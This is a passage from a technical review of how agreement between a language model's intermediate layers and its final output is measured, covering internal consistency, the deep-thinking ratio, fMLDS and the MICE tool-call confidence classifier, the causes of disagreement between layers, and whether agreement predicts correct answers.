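| A: divergence from layer 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B: P(True) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
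| B: divergence from layer 6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The model answers "True" to both A and B. With a cut-off of 0.5, three of the five intermediate layers (1, 4 and 5) match the answer to A, so A's internal consistency is 3/5, or 0.6. All five layers match the answer to B, so B scores 1.0.

The settling depths here are based on a threshold of 0.1 bits. The published threshold of 0.5 is meant for distributions over a full vocabulary and would be useless here, because no layer in either case is more than 0.30 bits from the output. At layer 1 of A, the average of 0.60 and 0.90 is 0.75, and the divergence is 0.811 − ½(0.469) − ½(0.971), or about 0.09. This is below the threshold, so A settles at layer 1. B's divergence stays at 0.24 until layer 6.

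Answer B scores higher on internal consistency, but answer A reaches its output distribution much earlier, as measured by settling depth. The measures disagree because B's first five layers favour "True" by only 55 to 45. Internal consistency uses only the top answer, so these layers count as full matches even though 55 to 45 is far from the final 99 to 1.

### First crossing and lasting agreement

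A's settling depth of 1 is strange, since layers 2 and 3 both favour "False". It arises because the published definition uses the running minimum, $\min_{j\le\ell} D_{t,j}$, which can never increase. The divergence in A rises from 0.09 to 0.30 by layer 3, but the running minimum stays at 0.09.

Using the running minimum of the divergence does not change which layer is recorded, although Chen and colleagues say they use it "to enforce a strict notion of settling". The running minimum first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself, so the definition records the first crossing and ignores any later rise.

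A stricter rule requires the divergence to stay below the threshold $\tau$ from that layer onwards:

$$c^{\text{last}}_t = \min\{\ell : D_{t,j} < \tau \ \text{ for all } j \ge \ell\}$$

Under this rule, A settles at layer 5 because layer 4 is 0.12 bits away. B still settles at layer 6, so the running minimum exaggerates the gap between the two cases but does not cause the reversal.

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, use the stricter rule. They present their measure as the deep-thinking ratio of Chen and colleagues and keep the values 0.5 and 0.85, but the two formulas can give different results for the same tokens. Lasting agreement never comes before the first crossing, so the stricter rule always gives an equal or higher ratio. Yauw and colleagues say the measure labels too many tokens as deep to be informative by itself.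 Their stricter rule may partly explain this, although they also tested smaller models.

The difference is probably smaller in practice than in the example. With a full vocabulary, an early layer can cross the 0.5-bit threshold by accident only if it gives substantial probability to the token that the final layer ranks highest. This is more likely when that token is a common word than when it is the result of a calculation.

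### Comparing hidden states directly

Some scores avoid the vocabulary altogether. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, compare the hidden states themselves over a span of several tokens. They average the span's hidden states at each layer to get one vector, $H_{S,\ell}$, and then compute a score they call fMLDS, a middle-layer disagreement score measured against the final layer:

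$$\mathrm{fMLDS}(S) = \frac1N\sum_{\ell=m}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{H_{S,\ell}\cdot H_{S,L}}{\lVert H_{S,\ell}\rVert\,\lVert H_{S,L}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum covers the $N$ layers from $m = \lfloor L/3\rfloor$ to $n = \lfloor 2L/3\rfloor$. In a 32-layer model, those are the twelve layers from 10 to 21. Unlike internal consistency, which rises with agreement, fMLDS rises with disagreement.

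fMLDS uses no unembedding, so it avoids the logit lens's bias towards particular words and applies equally well to a phrase or a sentence. However, the directions that carry information change from layer to layer, so two layers can encode the same answer and still have a large cosine distance. Two nearly parallel vectors can also produce different top tokens when the leading candidates have similar scores.

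Averaging states over tokens before comparing them can also hide disagreement. Suppose a middle layer's states for two tokens are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the final layer's state for each is (1, 0). Each token's middle state has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to its final state, but the two middle states average to (1, 0), so the similarity between the averages is 1.

Subbalakshmi and colleagues use the score to choose between possible continuations, by maximising

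$$\log p_S - \alpha\,\mathrm{fMLDS}(S)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability the model gives to the span and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a span with a log probability of −2.0 and an fMLDS of 0.5 totals −2.5. It loses to a slightly less probable span with −2.2 and 0.2, which totals −2.4.

Their other score, ConMLDS, compares each middle layer with the next one instead of with the last layer. It measures how smoothly the representation changes between layers. A representation can change smoothly and still end in a quite different output, so ConMLDS is related to consistency with the output but does not measure it.

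### Training a classifier on the similarities

All the scores so far fix in advance what agreement should mean, apart from the learned layer weights. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, let a classifier work it out from examples. Their task is to judge tool calls, which are commands that a language model writes to operate other software, for instance to run a search or delete a file. MICE stands for model-internal confidence estimators, and it works as follows:

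1. The model writes a tool call $y$, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each intermediate layer $i$, the logit lens gives the top token for every position in the call. Together these tokens form a preliminary string $y^{(i)}$ of the same length.
3. BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, compares each preliminary string with $y$. It encodes both strings with a separate language model and aligns their tokens, so similar words can earn partial credit.
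4. A classifier receives these similarities, $s_i$, along with the model's raw confidence $c$, which is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in the call. It returns a probability that the call is correct.

In the logistic-regression version, the last step is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_0 c + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} w_i s_i$$

For the 32-layer Llama3-8B-Instruct, the classifier takes 31 similarities and the raw confidence as inputs. Another version replaces the regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Subramani and colleagues trained both versions on 1,500 tool calls covering 50 software interfaces, and counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

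The classifier can give similarity a negative weight. If $w_5$ is negative, for example, greater similarity between the layer 5 representation and the final output lowers the estimated chance that the call is correct.

MICE returns a probability, so researchers can test its calibration directly, whereas internal consistency is meant only to rank answers. But MICE needs labelled examples for each model. It also uses the raw confidence, which comes from the output alone, so a MICE score can be accurate even if the intermediate layers contributed nothing.

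### Choices that change a score

The six-layer example shows how much depends on small decisions. Each row below applies a different rule to the same probabilities.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching layers, cut-off 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of matching layers, cut-off 0.58 in layers 1 to 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share of matching layers, layers 4 and 5 only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First layer within 0.1 bits of the output | 1 | 6 |
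| First layer to stay within 0.1 bits | 5 | 6 |
| First layer to stay within 0.1 nats | 4 | 6 |
| First layer from which the top answer stays "True" | 4 | 1 |

The second row matters for Xie and colleagues because they use each layer's median over the dataset as its cut-off. If the median in layers 1 to 5 were 0.58, each of those layers in B would count as "False". B's internal consistency would then fall from 1.0 to 0, below A's, even though the model and the question were the same.

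A score averaged over all layers includes the early ones, where the logit lens is least reliable. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), most of the lens's top predictions in early layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. This noise lowers the score more when more answers are permitted. Suppose 10 of 31 intermediate layers are noise and the other 21 all match the output. The expected score is 0.84 with two balanced answers, because the noisy layers match about half the time, but 0.68 with a full vocabulary, because they almost never match.

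Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested several layer ranges for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, judging answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Layers 10 to 21 gave 48.1%, narrower ranges gave 45.1 to 45.9%, and using all layers gave 42.8%. They label this a test of ConMLDS, but the figures for layers 10 to 21 are identical to those they report elsewhere for fMLDS. The comparison may mix two scores, which weakens the case for that range.

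Measures differ in which tokens they score. Xie and colleagues read only the answer token, while the deep-thinking ratio covers every token the model writes. Chen and colleagues show a response from GPT-OSS-120B in which words such as "and" and "is" often settle in early layers, while tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle in later ones. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much of a response is connecting prose.

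Dividing by length can change which answer scores higher. Chen and colleagues show two answers to one competition problem. The wrong answer has 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% are deep-thinking tokens, and the correct one has 3,725, of which 19.0% are. That is about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong answer and 710 in the correct one, so ranking the answers by count would reverse their order. For MICE, Subramani and colleagues left formatting tokens out of the raw confidence because those tokens appear in every tool call and made the estimate noisier.

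Agreement can be scored using only the top token or the whole distribution. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, uses the top token and defines the settling layer as the first layer from which it always matches the final layer's. This is the last rule in the table, and it puts B far ahead of A. Top tokens also need much less storage than whole distributions. For each token it generates, a 32-layer model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens produces about 4.1 million probabilities but only 32 top predictions. Subramani and colleagues found that whole distributions worked less well for MICE than comparing the decoded strings.

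The score also depends on the distance measure. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ratio's correlation with accuracy on one mathematics benchmark went from 0.869 to −0.698. They suggest that numerical instability caused the change. But they kept the same settings, including a threshold of 0.5, which is much stricter for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the experiment changed both the formula and the strictness of the test. If the final layer assigns a token a probability of 1, an earlier layer must assign it about 0.71 to come within 0.5 bits under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with about 0.3 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

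Raising the threshold $g$ lowers the deep-thinking ratio because tokens settle earlier. Raising the threshold $\rho$ also lowers it, because fewer layers count as late. In the 24-layer GPT-OSS-20B, $\rho = 0.8$ covers layers 20 to 24, and $\rho = 0.95$ only layers 23 and 24. Chen and colleagues write in their discussion that a lower $\rho$ narrows the band of late layers and reduces the ratio, but their formula implies the opposite.

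*Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence as log 2, which is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms or about 0.693 nats with natural logarithms. A threshold of 0.5 nats is therefore looser than one of 0.5 bits. When the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer meets the 0.5-nat threshold by giving that token a probability of only about 0.12.

Chen and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, but they almost certainly used base 2, which gives values in bits. They report a positive trend at a threshold of 0.75, which is above the maximum possible value in nats. If they had used nats, every token would have settled at layer 1 and every ratio would have been zero.

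With equal weights, a match at layer 2 counts as much as a match just before the output. If three of five intermediate layers match the final output, including the last two, equal weights give an internal consistency of 0.6. Weighting the layers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 raises it to 0.8. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies weights across both layers and tokens, but it averages the probability of "yes" that each hidden state gives when the model judges whether it can answer a question. This average measures confidence rather than agreement, so it can be high even when the layers differ considerably.

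## Why do intermediate layers disagree with the final output?

Suppose a readout gives "False" at layer 20 of a 32-layer model that goes on to answer "True". A consistency score counts the mismatch but doesn't explain it. There are at least five possible causes:

- The computation is unfinished, and later layers add information that layer 20 lacks.
- The hidden state holds the answer in a form that the readout cannot decode.
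- The answer is there, but later layers still have to convert it into the output's language or format.
- Layer 20 holds a different answer, which later layers override.
- The readout errs and gives an answer that the hidden state does not support.

An override is the most worrying of these causes because the discarded answer may have been right, whereas converting an answer from English to Japanese is harmless. Several causes can also operate at different depths of the same model, and averaging over all its layers then mixes their effects.

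### Guesses in the early layers

Early layers have had little chance to gather context. Gupta and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as they continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common in the language over 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the final layer. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the final layer. First-layer guesses outside the thousand most common tokens almost never remained the top choice at the final layer. Gupta and colleagues argue that common tokens are the best guess for a model with no context, since the top ten make up about a quarter of all text.

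The layer at which the model's output token first ranks highest depends on the type of token. Determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. The layer also varies with a token's position in a multi-token name. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The first token of "New York City" will therefore match the top prediction at fewer layers than the last token will, for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

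On questions with fixed options, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them later. On multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B's leading option kept changing through the middle layers, with some preference for A. On a sentiment test, "positive" led on average until the last layer. A middle layer's "positive" may therefore be a default, which calls for a correction such as Xie and colleagues' balancing.

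### Refinement in the later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what the second half of a model contributes. They ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. If $\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ is what layer $\ell$ adds to the hidden state in a normal run, and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is what it adds after the skip, the change is

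$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that skipping the earlier layer does not change what the later layer adds.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. Except for a few layers at the top, skipping a second-half layer also had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. But the late layers mattered as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token distribution and computes few intermediate results that other layers reuse.

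The logit lens gave a matching result, with its distribution starting to approach the final one near the middle of the model. This would be weak evidence on its own because the lens often fails on early layers, but the skipping experiment does not use a lens. Ten problems is a small sample, though a follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), reports the same underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. It also notes that measures of effective depth need better validation.

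Refinement can still change the answer. Suppose "True" trails "False" by 1 in logits at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, and each later layer raises "True" by 0.1 relative to "False". "True" takes the lead at layer 51, although no layer makes an unusual change. Layers 40 to 49 disagree with the output only because the adjustment is incomplete.

### Disagreement and difficulty

Csordás and colleagues found that the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens was about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across factual questions that required different numbers of steps. If later layers carried out extra steps for harder problems, this average should have been deeper on those problems.

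Latent predictions appear to depend on difficulty, at least in models that process images. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed everyday photographs to three vision-language models and asked whether each photograph contained a given object. They used a tuned lens to follow the probability of "yes" through the layers, and counted how often the leading answer switched between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next. It switched more often as they added more blur or random noise and, on clean images, when the object was less prominent. Under heavy noise, the middle layers often kept a high probability of "yes" even as the final layers moved towards "no".

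The two results are compatible. In the example above, a harder question might leave "True" trailing by 3 at layer 40. If each layer still added 0.1, "True" would take the lead at layer 71 instead of 51. Agreement would come later even though each layer added the same amount, so late agreement alone doesn't show that a model performed a deeper computation.

The switches could also have less interesting explanations. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9, so anything that brings the probabilities closer together will produce more switches. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained their lenses only on text, so hidden states from heavily distorted photographs may be far from anything in that training, and some of the extra switching could come from the lens. The prominence ratings are rough too, since GPT-5 produced them from a list of each image's labels without seeing the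 image.

These switches between layers are separate from changes in the model's answer. On artificial scenes of coloured shapes, noise caused the models to change correct "yes" answers to "no", until accuracy on objects that were present fell towards zero. A model can switch many times between layers on a noisy image and still answer correctly.

### States that a lens misreads

At the first layer, the tuned lens mostly gives very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly gives rare ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rare tokens to a failure of the logit lens. Tens of thousands of vocabulary entries fall outside the thousand most common, so a lens that cannot decode the state and gives an almost random token will usually give a rare one. The result then disagrees with the final output regardless of what information the layer contains.

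The tuned lens can also fail because its learned constant may favour common words such as "the" regardless of the hidden state.

Gupta and colleagues tested for this by training a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight in the training objective. It remained the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, which they take as proof that the guesses come from the hidden state. The result is useful but not conclusive, because they reduced the weight of only one word, and the lens could still have learned a constant that raises other common words and "the" along with them. They also argue that a bias from training would appear at every layer, because every layer has the same objective. But a constant matters less once the hidden state carries a strong prediction, so it could easily dominate in the early layers only. A more direct check would be to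 apply the unembedding to the constant alone and see whether it gives "the".

Readout errors also occur in late layers, as with the strong preference for "True" in Llama-2-7B's penultimate layer.

### A change of language or format

A model's intermediate layers may favour one language, which researchers call the latent language, even when the output is in another. Llama 2 learned mainly from English text, and its latent language is usually English. When asked to translate "flower" into Japanese, such a model might favour "flower" at layer 20 and then output "花". An exact-match score would count this as a disagreement, although both words mean the same thing.

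*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests whether these switches reduce accuracy in Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and LLM-jp-3, a model trained on Japanese and English. Each model answered translation and cultural-knowledge questions after filler text in English, Japanese or Chinese, which took up 20% to 100% of the maximum input length. The logit lens and a language detector identified the dominant language at each layer in the second half of the model.

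The paper measures steadiness with a score for each candidate language $v$:

$$\mathrm{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{\ell} K_\ell\,(P_{\ell,v}+P_{\ell+1,v})}{\sum_{\ell} (P_{\ell,v}+P_{\ell+1,v})}$$

Here $K_\ell$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, and $P_{\ell,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $\ell$. Both sums include only the steps where the next layer's dominant language is not $v$. The model's overall score is the lowest across the candidate languages, and a lower score means a steadier latent language. If one language dominates every layer, its score is undefined (0/0).

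On English knowledge questions with English filler, LLM-jp-3's accuracy fell as its unsteadiness score rose (correlation of −0.97), but Gemma3's accuracy rose with the score (correlation of 0.98). The paper concludes that models do not always need a steady latent language, because they adapt to the target language near the final layers.

The correlations are poor evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible. Each is based on only five data points, and accuracy was close to zero in many of the Japanese and Chinese conditions. Gemma3's score stayed at about 0.02 while its accuracy fell from 0.29 to 0.12, so the correlation of 0.98 reflects tiny differences in the score. These figures show that accuracy can fall by more than half with almost no change in the steadiness of the latent language.

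Formatting causes similar mismatches. On multiple-choice questions, the middle layers of Llama3-8B sometimes ranked an option's lower-case letter highly when the output required a capital. On sentiment questions, they promoted "neutral", which wasn't one of the permitted answers. Adding the probabilities of "b" and "B" would fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix because "neutral" could be an early form of either permitted answer or a separate judgement.

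### Answers that later layers override

The clearest evidence that later layers can replace a better answer comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). They gave 11 models, all now old, up to 40 worked examples before each question in 14 text-classification datasets. In one condition, every example was systematically mislabelled. For instance, all positive reviews might be labelled "negative" and all negative ones "positive". They measured accuracy at each layer with the logit lens, using a median cut-off like the one Xie and colleagues later used.

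In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples until about layer 13, then rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. Predictions from layer 16 beat the full model's on all but one dataset. Llama-2-7B did better at layer 19 than at its final layer on all 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this pattern overthinking.

The model may have learned the prompt's new labelling, in which case its final answer was a reasonable response to the examples. To examine this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment dataset. The early layers then did no better than chance, so their earlier success must have depended on what the words mean, while the later layers were also following the pattern in the prompt. Whether the final answer is a mistake depends on whether the user wanted the model to follow the words'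 usual meanings or the prompt's pattern.

To find out which components were responsible, they set the outputs of late attention heads, late MLPs or whole late layers to zero. These are the average accuracies with false examples, in percent:

| Model | Full model | No late attention heads | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
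| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points. In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered about 10 points of accuracy, nearly as much as removing the late layers, and lowered accuracy by only about 1 point when the examples were correct. Setting all later layers to zero is mathematically the same as applying the logit lens at layer 16, so that result alone could reflect a quirk of the readout. Removing only the heads addresses this doubt, because the remaining layers still ran and the model produced its own answer. In GPT-NeoX, however, none of the removals changed accuracy by more than the standard error.

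Halawi and colleagues then searched for individual attention heads that copy false labels. If the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to "sport" when the model has to classify beet. They chose the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on a toy dataset. Removing these heads, about 1% of the model's total, narrowed the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped.

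For comparison, removing all the late heads closes about 40% of GPT-J's average gap. The two percentages are averaged differently, but they suggest that a few heads cause most of the gap attributable to late attention. The effect was less reliable when half the examples had correct labels. Removing the five heads then narrowed the gap by 15.1% on average, but widened it by about 20% on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs.

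Xie and colleagues suggest a related explanation for ordinary reasoning. They found that internal consistency fell when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they examined attention and the feed-forward networks to find out why. In the middle layers, attention from the answer token concentrated on the question and the written reasoning. They also trained a probe to predict the model's own answer from the last hidden state, and compared its direction with the vectors that each feed-forward network can add to the hidden state. The 0.1% of vectors closest to the probe's direction were mostly in the later layers. They infer that the middle layers gather the relevant information, while later layers determine the answer without fully using it.

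This analysis is correlational because Xie and colleagues did not change either component to test its effect on the answer. A layer can attend strongly to a token that has no influence on the output. Their comparison also favours late layers, because the probe's direction was learned from the last hidden state and such directions change with depth. The probe could therefore miss an early feed-forward network that promotes the same answer in a different direction. Halawi and colleagues did intervene in GPT-J and found that late attention heads mattered much more than late MLPs, but they studied false examples, which are a different problem from written reasoning.

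### Tests that separate the causes

A mismatch by itself fits all five causes, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the readout or the model's computation.

| Cause | Informative test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished computation | Copy the state into a run on another question | The other question's answer survives |
| State the readout cannot decode | Try a better-fitted readout, or copy the state | The final answer appears |
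| Change of language or format | Group tokens with the same meaning | The mismatch disappears |
| Override | Remove later components | The earlier answer returns |
| Readout error | Try another readout, or the readout's constant alone | The prediction changes, or appears without the state |

The easiest test is to use a second readout, but this helps only if the second readout can fail in different ways from the first. The logit lens and tuned lens use the same unembedding, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

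Activation patching avoids the lens by inserting a hidden state saved from one run into another run at the same layer and observing the output. Unlike Patchscopes, it can use ordinary questions for both runs. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it while Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question. The model answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted the state at a late layer, but it still answered with A, B, C or D when they inserted it at an early layer, because later layers could draw on the multiple-choice question at earlier positions.

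In three of the four models, this change occurred close to the depth at which the tuned lens placed the permitted options in the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens's estimate was too late because of the lower-case options and "neutral". Without patching, this formatting problem would have looked like unfinished computation. However, the experiment shows only the depth at which the model's state determines the type of answer. Swapping states between two multiple-choice questions, one with the answer A and the other C, would show when it determines the particular option.

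Ablation, the removal of a component, is the most direct test for an override, but a drop in accuracy after ablation has many possible explanations. The component may have been completing the computation or converting the answer, or its removal may have disrupted later layers. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that setting a head's output to zero can produce hidden states unlike those the model normally produces. This may partly explain why their ablations left much of the gap. They suggest using the head's average output instead of zero.

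Csordás and colleagues applied a version of this idea to whole hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the state at one token with an average state, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, replacing the state of any token in the problem changed these probabilities until about halfway through the model. After that it had little effect, presumably because later positions already had the information they needed from that token. So, at least on simple arithmetic, a mismatch at the answer token in the second half of the model is unlikely to mean that information from the question has yet to reach it.

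## Does agreement across layers predict a correct answer?

Answers that more of a model's layers agree on are correct more often, at least on the datasets researchers have checked. But the final-layer distribution already gives a confidence for each answer with no extra work. Agreement across intermediate layers helps flag wrong answers only if it adds information to this confidence.

Agreement across layers adds information beyond final-layer confidence if it helps predict which of several equally confident answers are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a final-layer confidence of 0.9, and 80 of them are right. If 54 of the 60 answers with high agreement are right (90%), but only 26 of the other 40 are (65%), agreement adds information. If both groups were 80% right, it would add none, even if answers with higher agreement were more accurate across the whole dataset. Most studies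 skip this test and instead compare a layer score with a confidence score to see which works better alone.

### Accuracy and agreement can move apart

Xie and colleagues tested internal consistency on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and Mixtral 8×7B. Besides PrOntoQA, they used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CoinFlip (whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone) and ProofWriter (logic puzzles with real concepts). Wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency than right ones.

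The relationship between consistency and accuracy depends on the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised accuracy but lowered internal consistency. Someone who used average internal consistency to decide whether to use it could therefore pick the less accurate option. Adding solved examples to the prompt generally raised consistency. Xie and colleagues suggest that false steps in the written reasoning cause the layers to make conflicting predictions, which would explain why the score can still separate good solutions from bad ones when every solution includes reasoning.

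Differences between models and datasets can also produce a misleading correlation. Mixtral's layers converged more reliably than Llama-2-7B's, and Mixtral was also more accurate. A plot that combines the two models could show accuracy rising with consistency even if consistency did not predict which of each model's answers were correct. Comparing several solutions from one model to the same question avoids this problem.

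### Voting among 40 solutions

Xie and colleagues had each model write 40 solutions per question and weighted each solution's vote by its internal consistency. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They also tried least-to-most prompting, which breaks a question into simpler sub-questions that the model answers in order.

The reported improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points across models match the method's lead over greedy decoding with chain-of-thought prompting, which produces one solution instead of 40. Plain self-consistency, which gives each of the 40 solutions one vote, accounts for much of the difference. Mistral-7B's mean accuracy was 71.2% with greedy decoding, 74.6% with plain voting and 76.1% with weighted voting, so 3.4 of the 4.9 points came from sampling more solutions.

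A stronger baseline uses only the final layer and measures confidence in each solution as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answer tokens. The table shows the lead of internal-consistency voting over each baseline, in percentage points averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Chain of thought: over plain voting | Chain of thought: over final-layer gap | Least-to-most: over plain voting | Least-to-most: over final-layer gap |
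|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

With chain of thought, internal consistency scores higher than the final-layer gap on all four models, by an average of 0.65 points. With least-to-most prompting, it scores lower on three of the four, and the differences average zero. Internal consistency scores higher in 17 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and prompting method, lower in 9 and the same in 6. Xie and colleagues overstate these results when they write that their method "consistently outperforms the others".

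The differences are also small given the size of the test sets. CoinFlip, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter have 500 questions each, so one percentage point is five questions. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the randomness from sampling solutions, but not from the choice of questions, which is the same for every seed. The accuracy figures depend on balancing the final answers between "True" and "False", as is done for the latent predictions.

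In one published example, the method works as intended. A PrOntoQA question says that Polly is a jompus and asks whether she is amenable. Mistral-7B's solution with the highest internal consistency follows the stated rules to the correct answer, "False". The solution with the lowest uses a made-up rule, that jompuses are impuses, and arrives at "True". Across the whole dataset, however, weighted voting raised Mistral-7B's chain-of-thought accuracy only from 58.0% to 59.8%, and using the final-layer gap gave 59.6%.

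Learned layer weights produced the larger gains. With weights fitted on 500 labelled examples per dataset, mean accuracy was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with the final-layer gap in all eight combinations of model and prompting method. The final-layer gap used no labelled examples, so the comparison favours the learned weights. CoinFlip also has only 500 questions, so the examples used to fit its weights must have either come from elsewhere or overlapped with the test set.

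Weights learned on PrOntoQA alone avoid the overlap on the other three datasets, and they did almost exactly as well as weights fitted to each dataset. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the same layers matter across tasks. This result is their best evidence for a real layer signal, but it is surprising because Llama-2-7B answered PrOntoQA at close to chance, so its correct and incorrect solutions there should give little guidance about which layers to trust. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from giving less weight to noisy early layers, which almost any fit would do.

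None of these experiments combines internal consistency with the final-layer gap. They leave open whether the two together would beat the gap alone.

### Adding layers to a trained confidence score

MICE, the tool-call classifier that combines layer similarities with the model's raw confidence, provides a more direct test. Subramani and colleagues trained it for three Llama 3 models and tested each version on 750 tool calls.

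The raw confidence was badly calibrated, with errors of 0.184 to 0.312 on a smoothed version of ECE. MICE reduced the error to between 0.025 and 0.050, but two methods that only recalibrate the raw confidence did about as well, with errors of 0.027 to 0.050. One of them divides the confidence range into 25 bins and replaces each raw value with the share of correct training examples in its bin. Good calibration on this task therefore doesn't require information from the intermediate layers.

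Calibration says little about usefulness. If 70% of a model's tool calls are correct, a score of 0.7 for every call is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding which calls to run. Subramani and colleagues therefore also measured the value of the decisions that a score leads to. A correct call earns 1 credit, a wrong one costs $c$ credits, and declining to act earns nothing. Running a call is worthwhile on average if

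$$\hat p - c(1-\hat p) > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated chance that the call is correct. If a wrong call costs as much as a correct one earns, the threshold is 0.5. If it costs nine times as much, as it might when the call deletes files, the threshold is 0.9.

They then removed parts of MICE's input and averaged the credits per call over the full range of thresholds:

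| Model | Confidence only, logistic regression | Confidence and layers, logistic regression | Confidence and layers, random forest | Layers only, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.129 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Adding the layers to confidence improves the logistic regression's score by 0.005 to 0.016 credits. A random forest that uses the layers gains more, beating the confidence-only regression by 0.024 to 0.040, probably because it can use interactions between layers that a weighted sum misses. A random forest with confidence as its only input scored between −0.012 and 0.010, but it is a poor baseline because a thousand deep trees can easily overfit a single number, and the regression scored much higher with the same input.

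The gain matters most when mistakes carry a large penalty. With a penalty equal to the reward, the random forest earned 0.100 credits per call over 750 test calls on Llama3-8B, compared with 0.035 for the confidence-only regression. With a penalty nine times the reward, the random forest earned 0.024 credits per call, while the regression earned nothing, the same as never acting.

This is good evidence that intermediate layers can add to final-layer confidence, but MICE lost its advantage over the recalibrated baselines when Subramani and colleagues trained it on 49 of the 50 software interfaces and tested it on the one left out. The random forest's average score for Llama3-8B fell from 0.144 to 0.096, while the better of the two baselines scored 0.118. The baselines had some advantage because their data included examples from every interface. But the drop suggests that MICE had partly learned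 which tools the model tends to misuse, possibly because the strings decoded from a layer differ between tools.

MICE also needs enough examples. The better recalibration method beat it when there were 150 or fewer, but with 300, MICE's random forest did better than that method did with all 1,500.

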